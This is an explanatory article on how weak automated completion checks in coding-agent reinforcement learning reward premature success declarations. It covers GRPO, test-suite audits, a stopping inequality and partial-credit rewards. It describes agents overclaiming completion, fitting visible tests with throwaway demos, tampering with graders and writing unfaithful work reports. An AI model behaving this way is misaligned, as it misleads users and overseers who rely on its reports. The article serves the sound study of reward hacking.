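# Weak completion checks in agent training and premature claims of success

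## What a completion check is and what it can get wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions. It runs commands, edits files, calls other programs, reads what comes back and picks its next step. The agent itself decides when to end the attempt, and it does so with a stop action, such as submitting its work or calling a function with a name like "finish" or "done". During training, an automatic procedure called the completion check, or verifier, then examines the result and decides whether the attempt earns a reward. The check can be a set of software tests, a script that inspects a database, or a judge model, which is a second language model that reads the attempt and decides whether it succeeded.

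Developers automate completion checks because training produces far more attempts than anyone would read. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model for 80 updates with 128 attempts per update, or 10,240 attempts in a single run. The check replaces a person who would know whether the work is finished. If it accepts unfinished work, an agent can earn the reward by stopping early and claiming success.

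### One task, from issue to reward

Many training tasks for coding agents come from GitHub, where open-source projects keep their code. Someone files an issue, a written bug report or request, and a developer answers it with a code change and tests to check that change. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, describes a pipeline that turns the change and its tests into a training task. The pipeline separates the developer's fix from the tests, returns the code to its state before the fix, and builds a script whose pass or fail becomes the reward. The team keeps the task if the script fails on the old code and passes once they apply the developer's fix, called the gold patch. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this is a weak test for accepting a task. It proves that some patch can earn the reward, but not that every correct patch will or that only correct patches will.

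One of their tasks comes from pandas, a Python library for data analysis. Its read_json function accepts either a file or JSON text passed directly. The issue is a request to deprecate passing the text directly, which means warning users that support for it will end and telling them to wrap the text in StringIO instead.

The agent gets the issue and the repository, but not the tests that will decide its reward, which are called hidden tests for that reason. It has a budget of 80 tool calls. In a plausible attempt, the agent searches for read_json, opens the right file, adds a warning, runs whatever tests the repository already contains, and submits the patch. The full record of commands, outputs, edits and messages is the trajectory. Other set-ups differ in the details. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent only two tools, one for shell commands and one for replacing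 text in a file, and caps an attempt at 100 turns. It also requires the stop action, so an attempt that runs out of turns without an explicit submission scores zero, whatever state the code is in.

After the agent submits its patch, the check applies it and runs two sets of tests: those that failed before and must now pass, and those that passed before and must still pass. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the agent wrote about its work.

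### How the reward changes the model

Reinforcement learning turns the number into a change in the model. It makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely next time and the choices in low-scoring attempts less likely. But a reward of 1 on an easy task is nothing special, so the method needs something to compare it with. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares attempts with one another. The model tries the same task several times, and each attempt counts by how far it beats or misses the group's average. An older method, PPO, relies on a second network, typically as large as the model itself, to supply the comparison; GRPO does without it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula for an attempt's "advantage":

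advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

In one group of eight attempts at the pandas task, all added a warning but only two passed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing attempt about −0.6. (Zhang and colleagues used a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which gives +0.75 and −0.25.) The update then favours everything the model produced in the two passing attempts, including the decision to stop, over everything it produced in the other six.

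The two passing attempts had reproduced the pandas developers' warning text. The hidden test passes only if that text matches exactly, but the text doesn't appear in the issue. Four of the other attempts failed only that test. Training on this group of attempts therefore pushed the model towards guessing the developers' wording.

If all eight attempts score the same, whether they all pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the rewards contribute nothing to the update. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, traces this to the design of GRPO, which calculates an attempt's advantage only by comparing it with other attempts at the same prompt. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe that builds on GRPO, therefore discards groups with identical scores and keeps sampling until the batch holds only groups with mixed scores. *What Broke &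 Why* (2026) notes that this requires extra generation, since the discarded attempts still use computing time.

When a model fails every attempt at a task, the check may be at fault. For example, one issue in moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, is that removing a nonexistent permission raises no error. The hidden test requires both the error and the exact message "No policy is associated with the given resource.", which is not in the issue description. The untrained model failed all eight attempts. After Zhang and colleagues added one sentence stating the message, it passed in seven.

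### How an attempt can end

The work may be finished or unfinished, the agent may say it is either, and the check may accept or reject it, in any combination.

| State of the work | Agent's statement | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | "Done" | Success, rewarded | False negative: no reward for correct work |
| Finished | "Not done" | Underclaim, rewarded anyway | Underclaim and false negative |
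| Unfinished | "Done" | Premature success declaration, rewarded (false positive) | Premature success declaration, no reward |
| Unfinished | "Not done" | Honest failure, rewarded by mistake (false positive) | Honest failure, no reward |
| Either | None | Reward without a claim | No reward, no claim |

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) records all three facts. Its agents steer a simulated two-armed robot and end an episode by calling "done" with a written report and a yes-or-no success claim. A hidden verifier then scores the physical outcome, and the agent never sees the verdict. The paper counts missing claims separately from false ones. This makes sense because, in the three configurations for which it breaks the claims down, every attempt without a claim had been cut off by a limit on tool calls or time.

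A premature success declaration is a stop presented as success although required work is missing. It covers both columns of the table's third row, so the definition does not depend on whether the agent was rewarded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies what it calls false success and takes each benchmark's own programmatic check as the truth. This method therefore counts a premature declaration as a success whenever the check wrongly accepts it.

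In an honest failure, the agent says that the task is not done. Advani's examples include a customer-service agent that admits it cannot apply an override and one that hands the customer to a human. The agent needs a way to report failure. Two of the four agent designs that Advani examined on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, write "success" whenever they complete a run, whatever the outcome. Advani left them out because a flag that is always the same doesn't show how the agent judged its own work.

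The table doesn't record effort, so it doesn't show whether an agent gave up. An agent gives up if it stops with budget left and something still to try. This is an honest failure if the agent admits it, and a premature success declaration if the agent submits the unfinished work as complete. An agent can also fail honestly without giving up, if it has tried everything it could.

A report that doesn't mention a gap in the work is harder to classify. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and sorted the incomplete reviews by whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or explicitly claimed full coverage. They class both the omission and the explicit claim as misleading. Calling the omission misleading seems right when the report reads like a finished review, since the reader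 will take it for one, though it is a weaker case than an outright false statement.

An agent can make a false claim of success without lying. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to repair a database with missing tables. It added calls to create the tables and announced that they would now exist. But its routine discarded every database command, because each one began with a comment. The agent found the fault only after the user restarted the server, saw the same errors and complained. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent knew its claim was false.

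*RUIBench* (2026), which has the coding agents Claude Code and Codex operate robots, supports the same conclusion. In the analysed episodes, about 70% of Claude Code's completion claims and 92% of Codex's were made without looking at the scene again. The agents had often already received evidence of failure. A fresh judge that saw only the final images each agent had received recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's as failures. This looks more like not checking than like concealment, though such figures cannot establish what an agent believed. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming so that it needs no inference about intent. That is the practical choice for premature success declarations too, because a trajectory shows what the agent did and said but not what it believed, and the reward is the same in either case.

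An agent that tampers with the grader edits the tests or the scoring script to get its work accepted, whereas a premature declaration of success leaves the check intact and relies, knowingly or not, on what it misses. *The Verification Horizon* treats all such reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, and separates the passive kind, which comes from gaps in the tests, from active exploitation such as fetching the original fix from the internet. The defences also differ. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, blocks tampering by rebuilding the program from the agent's source code and running it without the permissions it would need to write its own reward. Stopping programs that pass without doing the work required changing what the check demands. In one task on web-page layout, the value "display: block" is right for most elements on a page. The check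 gives credit for an element only if all its layout values are correct, so a program that prints that value every time does not pass.

### Where the check goes wrong

A false positive is wrong or unfinished work that the check accepts. Zhang and colleagues describe a patch for another pandas task that passes every original test but ignores the "into=" option, which worked before. The reward is the same whether that patch is considered wrong or unfinished. A false negative is correct, finished work that the check rejects, like the pandas warnings with the wrong wording.

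Both definitions depend on the word "correct", and what counts as correct can be disputed. Zhang and colleagues count a patch as correct if it resolves the problem as the issue describes it and breaks nothing that worked. In one task from MONAI, a medical imaging library, the issue describes a problem with how a function treats zero-dimensional arrays, but the hidden test also calls the function on the plain number 5. The two AI model families that audited the task never agreed. One family's verdict was that the issue covered only arrays. The other's was that the issue named the underlying cause and illustrated it with a plain number, so a correct fix had to handle numbers too. Any count of a check's errors includes some disputed cases like this.

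False positives come from three kinds of weak check. Tests can cover too little, so a patch that fixes the reported case can pass while a related case stays broken. A check can read only part of the result, such as one field in a database, and miss what the agent left undone elsewhere. A judge model can also rely on the agent's account of its work, which Yang and colleagues describe as rewarding the report rather than the work.

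### Two percentages that are easy to confuse

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts. Of these, 40 are correct, and the check accepts 38 of them. The other 60 are wrong or unfinished, and the check accepts 13.

The false-positive rate is the share of bad attempts that the check accepted, which was 13 of 60, or 22%. This differs from the share of accepted attempts that were bad, which was 13 of 51, or 25%.

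The two numbers sit close together in this example, which makes the mix-up easy, but they need not. Give the same check a weaker agent that gets only 10 attempts in 100 right. The false-positive rate is still 22%, yet about two thirds of what passes is now wrong, because there is so much more bad work to let through. With an agent that gets 80 right, the share falls to about 5%. (This assumes that the check errs at the same rates on every agent's work. Training can break that assumption, if the agent drifts towards whatever the check misses.)

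The chance that an agent passes the check after stopping with the work half done depends on the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong attempts that pass. How much of the rewarded behaviour is bad depends on the share of passing attempts that are wrong. Published audits often report neither the false-positive rate nor a figure that can be converted into it. For example, the 26% that Zhang and colleagues found is a share of distinct passing patches, and the 30% that Liu and colleagues found is the share of tasks on which a plausible wrong patch still earns full reward.

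## When stopping early pays more than finishing

Partway through a task, an agent can submit what it has, or keep working and submit later. Four numbers decide which choice earns more reward on average:

- *a*, the chance that the check accepts finished work
- *f*, the chance that it accepts the work as it stands
- *p*, the chance that further work finishes the task
- *c*, the cost of that further work, in units of reward

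Stopping now is worth *f*. If the agent continues, it finishes with probability *p*, and the check then accepts the work with probability *a*. If it doesn't finish, it submits the unfinished work anyway, which passes with probability *f*, as before. It pays *c* in both cases. Continuing is therefore worth

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f* − *c*

Subtracting *f*, the value of stopping, leaves *p*(*a* − *f*) − *c*. So continuing pays only if

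*p*(*a* − *f*) > *c*

Continuing gives a higher expected reward than stopping only if the chance of finishing, multiplied by the resulting improvement in the chance of passing, exceeds the penalty for the extra work. This condition doesn't include how much of the task is missing or how much the missing part matters to the user.

Suppose *a* = 0.95, *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1. If the check never accepts unfinished work, *f* is 0 and the left side is 0.475, well above *c*, so continuing is better. If a weak check accepts unfinished work 80% of the time, the left side falls to 0.075. Continuing is then worth 0.775 and stopping 0.8. The two are equal at *f* = 0.75, where *a* − *f* equals *c*/*p*, or 0.2. This threshold is lower on harder tasks. If further work succeeds only one time in five, stopping is better once *f* passes 0.45.

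For the check in the earlier example of 100 attempts, *a* is 0.95 and *f* averages about 0.22. That average looks safe, but tests usually give the same verdict every time they run on the same code, so one kind of unfinished work may nearly always pass while the rest almost never does. For an agent whose work is of the first kind, *f* would be close to 1. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), an experiment on training with lenient test suites, found a similar pattern, with mistaken rewards for real bugs concentrated on particular, predictable tasks even in a run whose average results looked harmless.

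The inequality assumes that a failed continuation leaves the work no worse and that the agent can still submit it. If the agent can't, continuing is worth only *pa* − *c*, and with the same numbers stopping is better from *f* = 0.375 upwards. The inequality also compares stopping now with only one further block of work, ignoring longer plans. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same simplification in its stopping rule for agents that repeatedly check and repair their own work. Finally, the inequality assumes that the reward depends only on the check's verdict, so that reporting "done" or "not done" earns the same reward, which would change if false claims were penalised.

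The agent doesn't have to know any of these numbers. The inequality describes which habit gets more reward over many attempts, whatever the agent intends, and training makes that habit more likely.

### Ten requirements, six tests

If a task has ten requirements and the tests check only six, an agent that has met those six gets no more reward for meeting the other four. In the inequality, *f* now equals *a*, so the left side is zero, and stopping yields more reward than continuing if further work carries any penalty.

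Six out of ten may even be generous. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a small coding agent on model-written tasks and measured how many of the stated requirements matched at least one grading test. Across five batches of tasks, the share ran from 28% to 38%. (A requirement without a matching test isn't necessarily free to skip, since skipping it may break something that another test covers.)

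All this assumes that the agent knows which six requirements the check covers. If it has to guess, the incentive is very different. The table gives the chance of passing if the agent gets everything it works on right and the check makes no mistakes about those six.

| Requirements finished | Agent knows the six and does them first | Agent picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 100% | 3% |
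| 8 | 100% | 13% |
| 9 | 100% | 40% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

For the guessing agent, meeting the tenth requirement raises the chance of passing more than meeting all the others combined. The table also shows why the size of the block matters. If the work on each requirement lowers the agent's return by 0.1, the seventh isn't worthwhile on its own, because it raises the chance of passing by only 3 percentage points. But the last four together lower the return by 0.4 and raise the chance of passing from almost nothing to certainty.

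Actual agents probably fall somewhere between the two columns. Suppose an agent learns over thousands of tasks that two of the ten requirements, say the documentation and a code clean-up, never have tests. It can then finish the other eight and stop without losing reward. Hiding the tests gives the agent a reason to complete an untested requirement only if it can't tell that requirement apart from the tested ones.

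*Building to the Test* (2026) compared coding agents that built a software library with the tests available and agents that built it without them. The agents with the tests passed them by putting the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo, and left the library itself unused or missing. That fits the first column. But the agents without the tests also built less of the library than the task required, which random guessing would not explain.

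Agents that stop early may have misjudged their chances of passing. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to a program in stages, agents stopped when their own tests passed. Only 52.7% of the stages that ended this way passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, and only 24.5% did so if the previous stage had failed. The hidden tests weren't especially obscure. In 60 stages examined more closely, the first expectation to fail was stated explicitly in the current or an earlier specification 34 times, and followed from those specifications another 12 times. An agent that assumes that passing its own tests makes acceptance nearly certain will stop even when another round of work would be worthwhile. Its wrong estimate of *f* is enough to explain this, even if the reward doesn't favour stopping.

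### Where the cost comes from

Many training setups don't penalize extra steps. In the pandas task, an attempt that passes after 10 tool calls gets the same reward of 1 as one that passes after 79. In such setups, any disadvantage to continuing has to come from something else.

**Discounting** makes a reward worth less the later it arrives. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, use it to define good stopping for models that gather information, for instance by asking a patient questions before a diagnosis. After each answer, the model either continues or terminates. The objective is to maximise the expected value of

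Σₜ γᵗ · 1{aₜ = terminate} · r(x, yₜ)

Here aₜ is the model's choice at step *t*, and r(x, yₜ) is the reward for the answer yₜ to problem *x* at that step. The middle factor is 1 at the step where the model terminates and 0 at all others, so only that step contributes to the sum. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1. Delay doesn't change the reward when γ = 1, but each extra step reduces it by 5% when γ = 0.95.

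If the first example's fixed cost of 0.1 is replaced by discounting over ten further steps at γ = 0.95, continuing keeps about 60% of its value, and the value of *f* above which stopping is better falls from 0.75 to about 0.41. But if *f* is 0, stopping earns no reward, so no amount of discounting can make it better than continuing. By this calculation, discounting favours unfinished work only when the check is weak.

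Training can teach an agent to stop early even when stopping early doesn't earn more reward. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on AppWorld with a method that reruns the task's checks after every turn and rewards progress. They compared a discount factor of γ = 0.95 with γ = 1, which applies no discounting. With discounting, their 9-billion-parameter model used 24.1 turns on hard tasks instead of 31.2, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%. On easy tasks, success fell from 95.2% to 88.6%. These shorter attempts were failing the checks, so stopping short didn't earn the reward. Ma and colleagues trace the loss to tasks where every attempt succeeds. The shortest attempt at those tasks nearly always gets the most credit, so the model learns to use fewer turns. It apparently carries that habit over to tasks that need more.

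Discounting can also work as intended. *GEM* (2025), a collection of training environments, includes a game in which the model must guess a number between 1 and 50 and is told after each guess whether the target is larger or smaller. Lower values of the discount factor γ pushed the model towards binary search, the fastest method. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, for language models that reason before answering, a γ close to 1 keeps correctness the priority, while heavy discounting favours shorter attempts even if they succeed less often.

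**Length penalties** directly lower the reward based on how many tokens an attempt uses. In the version Kim and colleagues used, a passing attempt gets a reward of 1 if the agent generates at most *N* tokens. Beyond that, the reward is 1 − *k* ln(*n*/*N*), where *n* is the number of tokens generated and *k* sets the strength of the penalty. With *k* = 0.1, for example, a passing attempt that uses 2*N* tokens loses about 0.07. A failed attempt gets 0 at any length, so the penalty only affects how passing attempts rank against each other.

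A "pass" means only that the tests accepted the work. If a finished and an unfinished attempt both pass and both exceed the allowance, the shorter one, often the unfinished one, gets the higher reward. Kim and colleagues report that the penalty reduced length without noticeably hurting performance. But they also used tests to measure performance, so their result can't rule out that the agent dropped work no test covered.

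Other penalties have reduced success rates more. In *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026), adding such a penalty to a search agent's training cut its average attempt from 5.41 turns to 4.66. Its success rate on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard research questions, fell from 29.5% to 22.6%.

**Limits on turns and tokens** don't matter until an agent gets close to them. Then, if it continues, it may run out before it can submit, and in the Arctic-SWE set-up such an attempt scores zero. In the first example, with *f* = 0.8 and no other penalty for continuing, a 9% risk of running out is enough to make stopping the better choice. Kim and colleagues use a milder rule, under which a correct solution that hits a limit still earns 0.5. Some recipes penalise length gradually instead. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes how DAPO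 penalises responses in proportion to how far they overrun a threshold, and how LEASH tightens its penalty when responses exceed a target length and relaxes it when they are shorter.

**The risk of breaking work that already passes** can make stopping early the better choice even when further work has no charge or limit. Wu and colleagues consider another repair worthwhile only if the expected gain from fixing wrong work exceeds the expected loss from damaging right work, plus any allowance for the computation used. In some of their measurements, a repair damaged valid work about 94% of the time. In a deliberately difficult test on school mathematics, the share of valid solutions was 60.6 percentage points higher when stopping by their rule than when always making five repairs.

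Their rule is meant to protect correct work, but an agent in training has the same reason to protect work that merely passes. With *f* = 0.8 and *c* = 0, stopping is the better choice if a failed continuation has more than about a 19% chance of making passing work fail. With *f* = 0, there is no passing work to break. It is hard to say how often coding agents do such damage. Kim and colleagues found that 24.8% of their agent's failures introduced a regression, meaning that the patch broke something that had worked. That figure doesn't measure the risk of one more edit, and an agent that notices the damage can undo it.

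### When continuing costs nothing

If none of these costs applies, *c* is zero and stopping early no longer gives a higher expected reward than continuing. Further work raises the expected reward as long as *a* exceeds *f*. When *a* and *f* are equal, as they are after the sixth requirement, stopping and continuing give the same expected reward. A weak check can remove the reason to finish, but stopping is the better choice only if continuing has some cost, however small.

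Research on noisy rewards uses the same difference. Averaged over all attempts, *a* − *f* is the check's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, called Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that after GRPO compares the attempts in a group, the average advantage of right answers over wrong ones has the same sign as this index, so learning goes in the right direction if the index is positive and reverses if it is negative. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that the group comparison cancels the false-positive rate as a separate term, leaving a signal scaled by the index.

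By that standard, many weak checks are good enough. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports that weak test suites in actual use fall well inside the positive range, and its training runs did not amplify wrong solutions. But these results don't include a penalty for continuing. With one, the gap between *a* and *f* has to exceed *c*/*p* rather than just zero. A check can therefore be good enough to teach a model which answers are right but too weak to make finishing a long task worthwhile.

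Without a penalty for extra steps, the reward gives the agent no reason to stop promptly either. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-TRACE* that a pass-or-fail reward at the end treats all passing attempts alike, however long they are. A model can then learn to fill its attempts with repeated navigation, speculative edits and unnecessary test runs. They call this trajectory inflation. They compared this reward with one that also scored how the agent worked, including whether it kept to a reasonable number of steps. With the second reward, their larger model used 27,600 tokens per issue instead of 30,600 and solved 63.5% of issues instead of 61.1%. The roughly 10% drop in tokens suggests some padding under the pass-or-fail reward, but not much.

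Other training runs support this. The reasoning of Kim and colleagues' agent grew longer from round to round until they introduced their penalty. Liu and colleagues saw longer conversations when they gave CaRT additional reinforcement learning. Their reward scored each decision to stop or continue as right or wrong and did not penalize the extra questions.

Attempts can also grow longer because agents lose their history. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which a configuration error caused summarisation of the full history to fail 98.3% of the time, leaving agents with only a short fragment. The agents repeated work they had already completed, and the average attempt grew from 22 turns to 30. A length penalty would have reduced the reward for these longer attempts without restoring the lost history.

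## Test suites that pass unfinished code

Whether an agent gains by stopping early depends largely on *f*, the chance that the check accepts the work as it stands. For coding tasks, *f* depends on tests that developers usually wrote for a different purpose.

### Why ordinary tests let wrong patches through

The tests that must start passing, which developers call fail-to-pass tests, check the requested change, and those that must keep passing, called pass-to-pass tests, check that nothing else has broken.

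One training task comes from doccmd, a program that runs commands on the code examples in documentation files. The issue is a request for doccmd to accept whole directories and search them. According to Liu and colleagues, the task has two fail-to-pass tests and 47 pass-to-pass tests.

Dataset builders usually screen a task by running its tests on the old code and on the gold patch, which removes many broken tasks. Liu and colleagues started with 21,099 candidates from three public collections and dropped 3,238, including 1,652 whose gold patch didn't pass the tests meant for it. But this screening doesn't include running the tests on a wrong or half-finished patch.

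There is little reason to expect a task's tests to reject an unfinished patch. They are regression tests, written by a developer who already has the fix and wants to make sure the same bug doesn't come back. To serve as a specification for a stranger's patch, they would also have to rule out the wrong fixes a stranger might try. *The Verification Horizon* adds that the purpose of a change may depend on offline discussions or project conventions, which the issue records only in part. The Qwen Team writes that tests take few resources to run at scale and are fairly robust, but cover "only a thin layer of intent".

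Some tests check even less than the developer intended. One test in the collections that Liu and colleagues examined contains the line "assertTrue(len(acls), 1)". The developer presumably meant to check that the list has exactly one entry. But assertTrue checks only its first argument and uses the second as the error message, so the assertion passes for any list that isn't empty.

People who build these collections mostly screen for tests that require too much, rather than tests that pass unfinished code. SWE-rebench, one of the three collections, uses language models to look only for warning signs of this fault, such as a test that requires a name missing from the issue. Liu and colleagues point out that this screening would not reveal whether a wrong patch passes.

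Judging a test suite just by reading it is also hard. The Qwen Team built an agent that inspects a task and judges whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The team compared its judgments with human labels using the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect judge. The version that was best at judging whether tests match instructions scored 81 on that question and 91 on clarity.

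Hidden tests still stop some shortcuts. The Qwen Team reviewed attempts by one of its models and found signs of overfitting to the visible tests in 30% of them. Those attempts passed the task's check 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. This is only a correlation, and the model may overfit more on tasks it finds hard, but the lower pass rate suggests that fitting the visible tests doesn't guarantee a reward.

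### Wrong patches written on purpose

To find out whether wrong patches could pass the tests, Liu and colleagues had an agent write some. The agent ran on the language model Qwen3.8-27B and had access to the issue, the gold patch, the tests and a command line. It wrote patches that a competent programmer might submit after reading only the issue. Some fixed the reported case but not the general one, and others took a shortcut that satisfied the wording of the issue. The agent then ran each patch through the same scorer that computes the reward in training. If a wrong patch earned full reward, Liu and colleagues classed the task's tests as too loose.

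They put 5,351 of the 17,861 remaining tasks in this class, or 30.0%. Three examples show how the tests fail.

- **Pillow**, an image library, raised an error when asked to invert a black-and-white image. The issue describes the expected result as an image with every pixel flipped. The only fail-to-pass test calls the function and ignores what it returns. A patch that returned the image unchanged earned full reward.
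- **Amaranth**, a Python library, had a class called EnumMeta that the issue asks developers to rename EnumType. The agent added one line that made EnumType a second name for the old class. It renamed nothing and passed all 20 tests.
- **doccmd** received a patch that searches directories only for the two file extensions in the issue's example. It ignores the user's own settings and silently skips every other type of file. It also earned full reward.

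The doccmd patch is the clearest case of unfinished work, because the example in the issue works but the general feature is missing. An agent at this point already has an *f* of 1, so supporting the user's other file types would take more work and add nothing to the reward.

The 30.0% figure could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the agent may have missed wrong patches that would pass. It also excludes 307 tasks that had both loose tests and an inadequate gold patch, which Liu and colleagues counted under a different heading. It could be too high because the scorer shows only that a patch passed, and Liu and colleagues relied on the model to judge that the patch was wrong. When they later used the same model to strengthen the 5,351 test suites, it classified 281 of them as not weak. Removing those would lower the figure to 28.4%.

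### Wrong patches from ordinary attempts

An agent told to look for holes in a test suite may find some that an agent trying to solve the task would never reach. Zhang and colleagues therefore examined patches from ordinary attempts at 512 tasks from SWE-Gym, another public collection. They first removed or repaired tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes. An untrained model then tried each task eight times and produced 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests.

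Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, labelled each patch without seeing the tests or the gold patch. Zhang and colleagues counted a patch as a false positive only if both models labelled it incorrect and a counterexample confirmed it. A counterexample is a short program that gives the same output on the old code and with the gold patch, but a different output with the patch under review. It therefore shows that the patch broke something that worked before and that a correct fix would have left alone.

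The pandas patch from the task pandas-50796 is an example. It ignores the "into=" option of the to_dict methods, which turn a table into Python dictionaries. The option lets the caller choose which type of dictionary to get back.

The patch passed the fail-to-pass tests because it made the requested change as far as those tests checked, and it passed the pass-to-pass tests because none of them exposed the fault in "into=". A counterexample that uses the option gives the same result on the old code and the gold patch, but a different result on the model's patch. The fault was common, as five of the six distinct passing patches for this task were false positives. The model could have found the problem by trying the option once before submitting, but this extra check wouldn't have raised its reward.

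Zhang and colleagues confirmed that 484 of the 1,854 passing patches (26.1%) were false positives. Another 37.3% were undetermined, and both models labelled the remaining 36.6% correct. The undetermined group includes 172 patches that both models called incorrect but that had no working counterexample. Counting these as false positives would raise the share to 35.4%.

The models' verdicts often differed. Claude labelled 705 patches incorrect and GPT labelled 1,088. Two researchers checked 15 of the 484 confirmed false positives by hand, without seeing the models' verdicts. One judged 10 of them incorrect and the other judged 12 incorrect, so some of the 484 may be acceptable changes in behaviour.

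For premature success declarations, the larger problem is that the method cannot count a patch that does half of what the issue asks and breaks nothing. A counterexample of this kind requires the old code and the gold patch to give the same output. The doccmd shortcut has none on the feature it leaves unfinished, because the old code doesn't support directories and the gold patch does. The 26.1% therefore measures damage to existing features. Unfinished patches may be among the undetermined ones, or among those that both models wrongly approved.

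### Why 30% and 26% are not comparable

The 30% is a share of tasks, while the 26% is a share of passing patches. If a task has 100 distinct passing patches and one is wrong, the task counts toward the 30% as having tests that are too loose, just as it would if all 100 were wrong. Only one of its 100 patches counts toward the 26% as a false positive.

Counting by task, Zhang and colleagues confirmed a false positive in 224 of the 432 tasks with at least one passing patch, or 52%. This figure is more comparable to the 30% and considerably higher, even though it counts only damage to existing features. The audits used different collections of tasks, which may explain the difference. The number of patches may also contribute, because eight attempts by a fairly small model can go wrong in more ways than the few patches an agent writes as a probe. If so, the 30% understates how many test suites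 would accept a wrong patch in practice.

### Credit for the share of tests passed

With a pass-or-fail reward, a patch that fails one test gets the same reward as no patch at all. If every attempt in a group fails, the model learns nothing from them. An obvious alternative is to reward each attempt in proportion to the tests it passes:

reward = tests passed ÷ total number of tests

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *CodeLift* that this can make the incentive much worse. In the doccmd task, the original code already passes 47 of 49 tests, so an agent that submits it unchanged would earn 0.96. Completing the task would raise that to 1.

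With *p* = 0.5, continuing is worth only about 0.02 more than stopping immediately, before subtracting any penalty for continuing. If the penalty is larger than that, the agent does better by submitting the untouched code. Editing the code is also risky, because breaking three existing tests would lower the reward by 0.06, more than the agent could gain by completing the whole task.

The doccmd numbers aren't unusual. Pass-to-pass tests far outnumber fail-to-pass tests in most issues in R2E-Gym, the collection Xu and colleagues used. The number of tests per feature also varies widely. One feature may have a single difficult test while another has a hundred trivial ones, so an agent can earn nearly all the reward without attempting the difficult part.

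Xu and colleagues trained a model with this reward, and its performance collapsed early. Among patches that changed the test results, the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for making progress. Patches that left the share of passing tests unchanged received 58.3% of the positive advantages, so the training favoured attempts that had made no measurable progress. Such attempts can score above average only if others in the group do worse, for instance by breaking something.

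CodeLift, their alternative, recalculates the importance of each test from the attempts in the group. It first combines tests that the same attempts pass and fail, so that a hundred tests with identical results count as one. It also combines attempts with identical results. Each group of tests then gets the weight

*w* = *d* ÷ (sum of *d* over all groups of tests)

where *d* is the share of distinct result patterns in which that group of tests fails. If every attempt passes a test, its *d* is 0 and it no longer affects the reward.

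Suppose three attempts at the doccmd task produce three different patterns, and one of the two new tests is harder than the other. The 47 old tests get no weight because every attempt passes them. The easier new test fails in one of the three patterns and the harder one fails in two, so their weights are 1/3 and 2/3.

| Attempt | Pass or fail | Share of tests | CodeLift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all 49 tests | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
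| Fails only the harder new test | 0 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Leaves the code unchanged | 0 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

The finished attempt now scores well above the other two. In Xu and colleagues' training run, the ratio of average penalty to average reward fell from 3.71 to 1.08, and 81.6% of positive advantages went to patches that made progress. The trained model solved 38.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 GitHub issues, compared with 34.6% after training with a pass-or-fail reward. Only 1.2 points of that 3.7-point gain came from the new weights, and the rest came from also scoring intermediate versions of the code. They used the same random seed for every method, so the comparison doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs.

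A simpler correction is to calculate the share of tests passed separately for new and old tests and take the harmonic mean of the two. Unchanged code then earns 0 because it passes none of the new tests. This prevented the collapse, but the model solved 34.5% of the issues, about the same as a model trained with a pass-or-fail reward.

Partial credit can still favour unfinished work. If no attempt in a group passes the harder test, the attempt that fails only that test gets the highest score. Training then makes everything in that attempt more likely, including the decision to stop there. Under a pass-or-fail reward, every attempt in the group would have received the same score, and the group would not have affected training. Once another attempt passes every test, the unfinished one falls below the average, as it does in the table. But this correction happens only if the suite includes the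 harder test, because changing the weights cannot create a reward for a requirement that has no test.

### Tests written by a model

Developers also use language models to write tests, which makes it possible to build tasks for code that has few tests. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a coding model both to repair code, as BugFixer, and to write a test that reproduces the reported bug, as TestWriter. TestWriter earns a reward of 1 if its test fails on the old code and passes with the gold patch in place.

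This is the same condition that tasks must meet to enter a training collection, so it has the same gap. A test can earn full reward even if a wrong patch would also pass it. In the Amaranth task, for instance, a test that only imports the name EnumType would earn full reward because it fails before the renaming and passes afterwards, but it would also pass with the one-line shortcut. Yang and colleagues report that false positives occasionally occurred in training because the tests didn't cover enough of the bug, but they don't give a rate.

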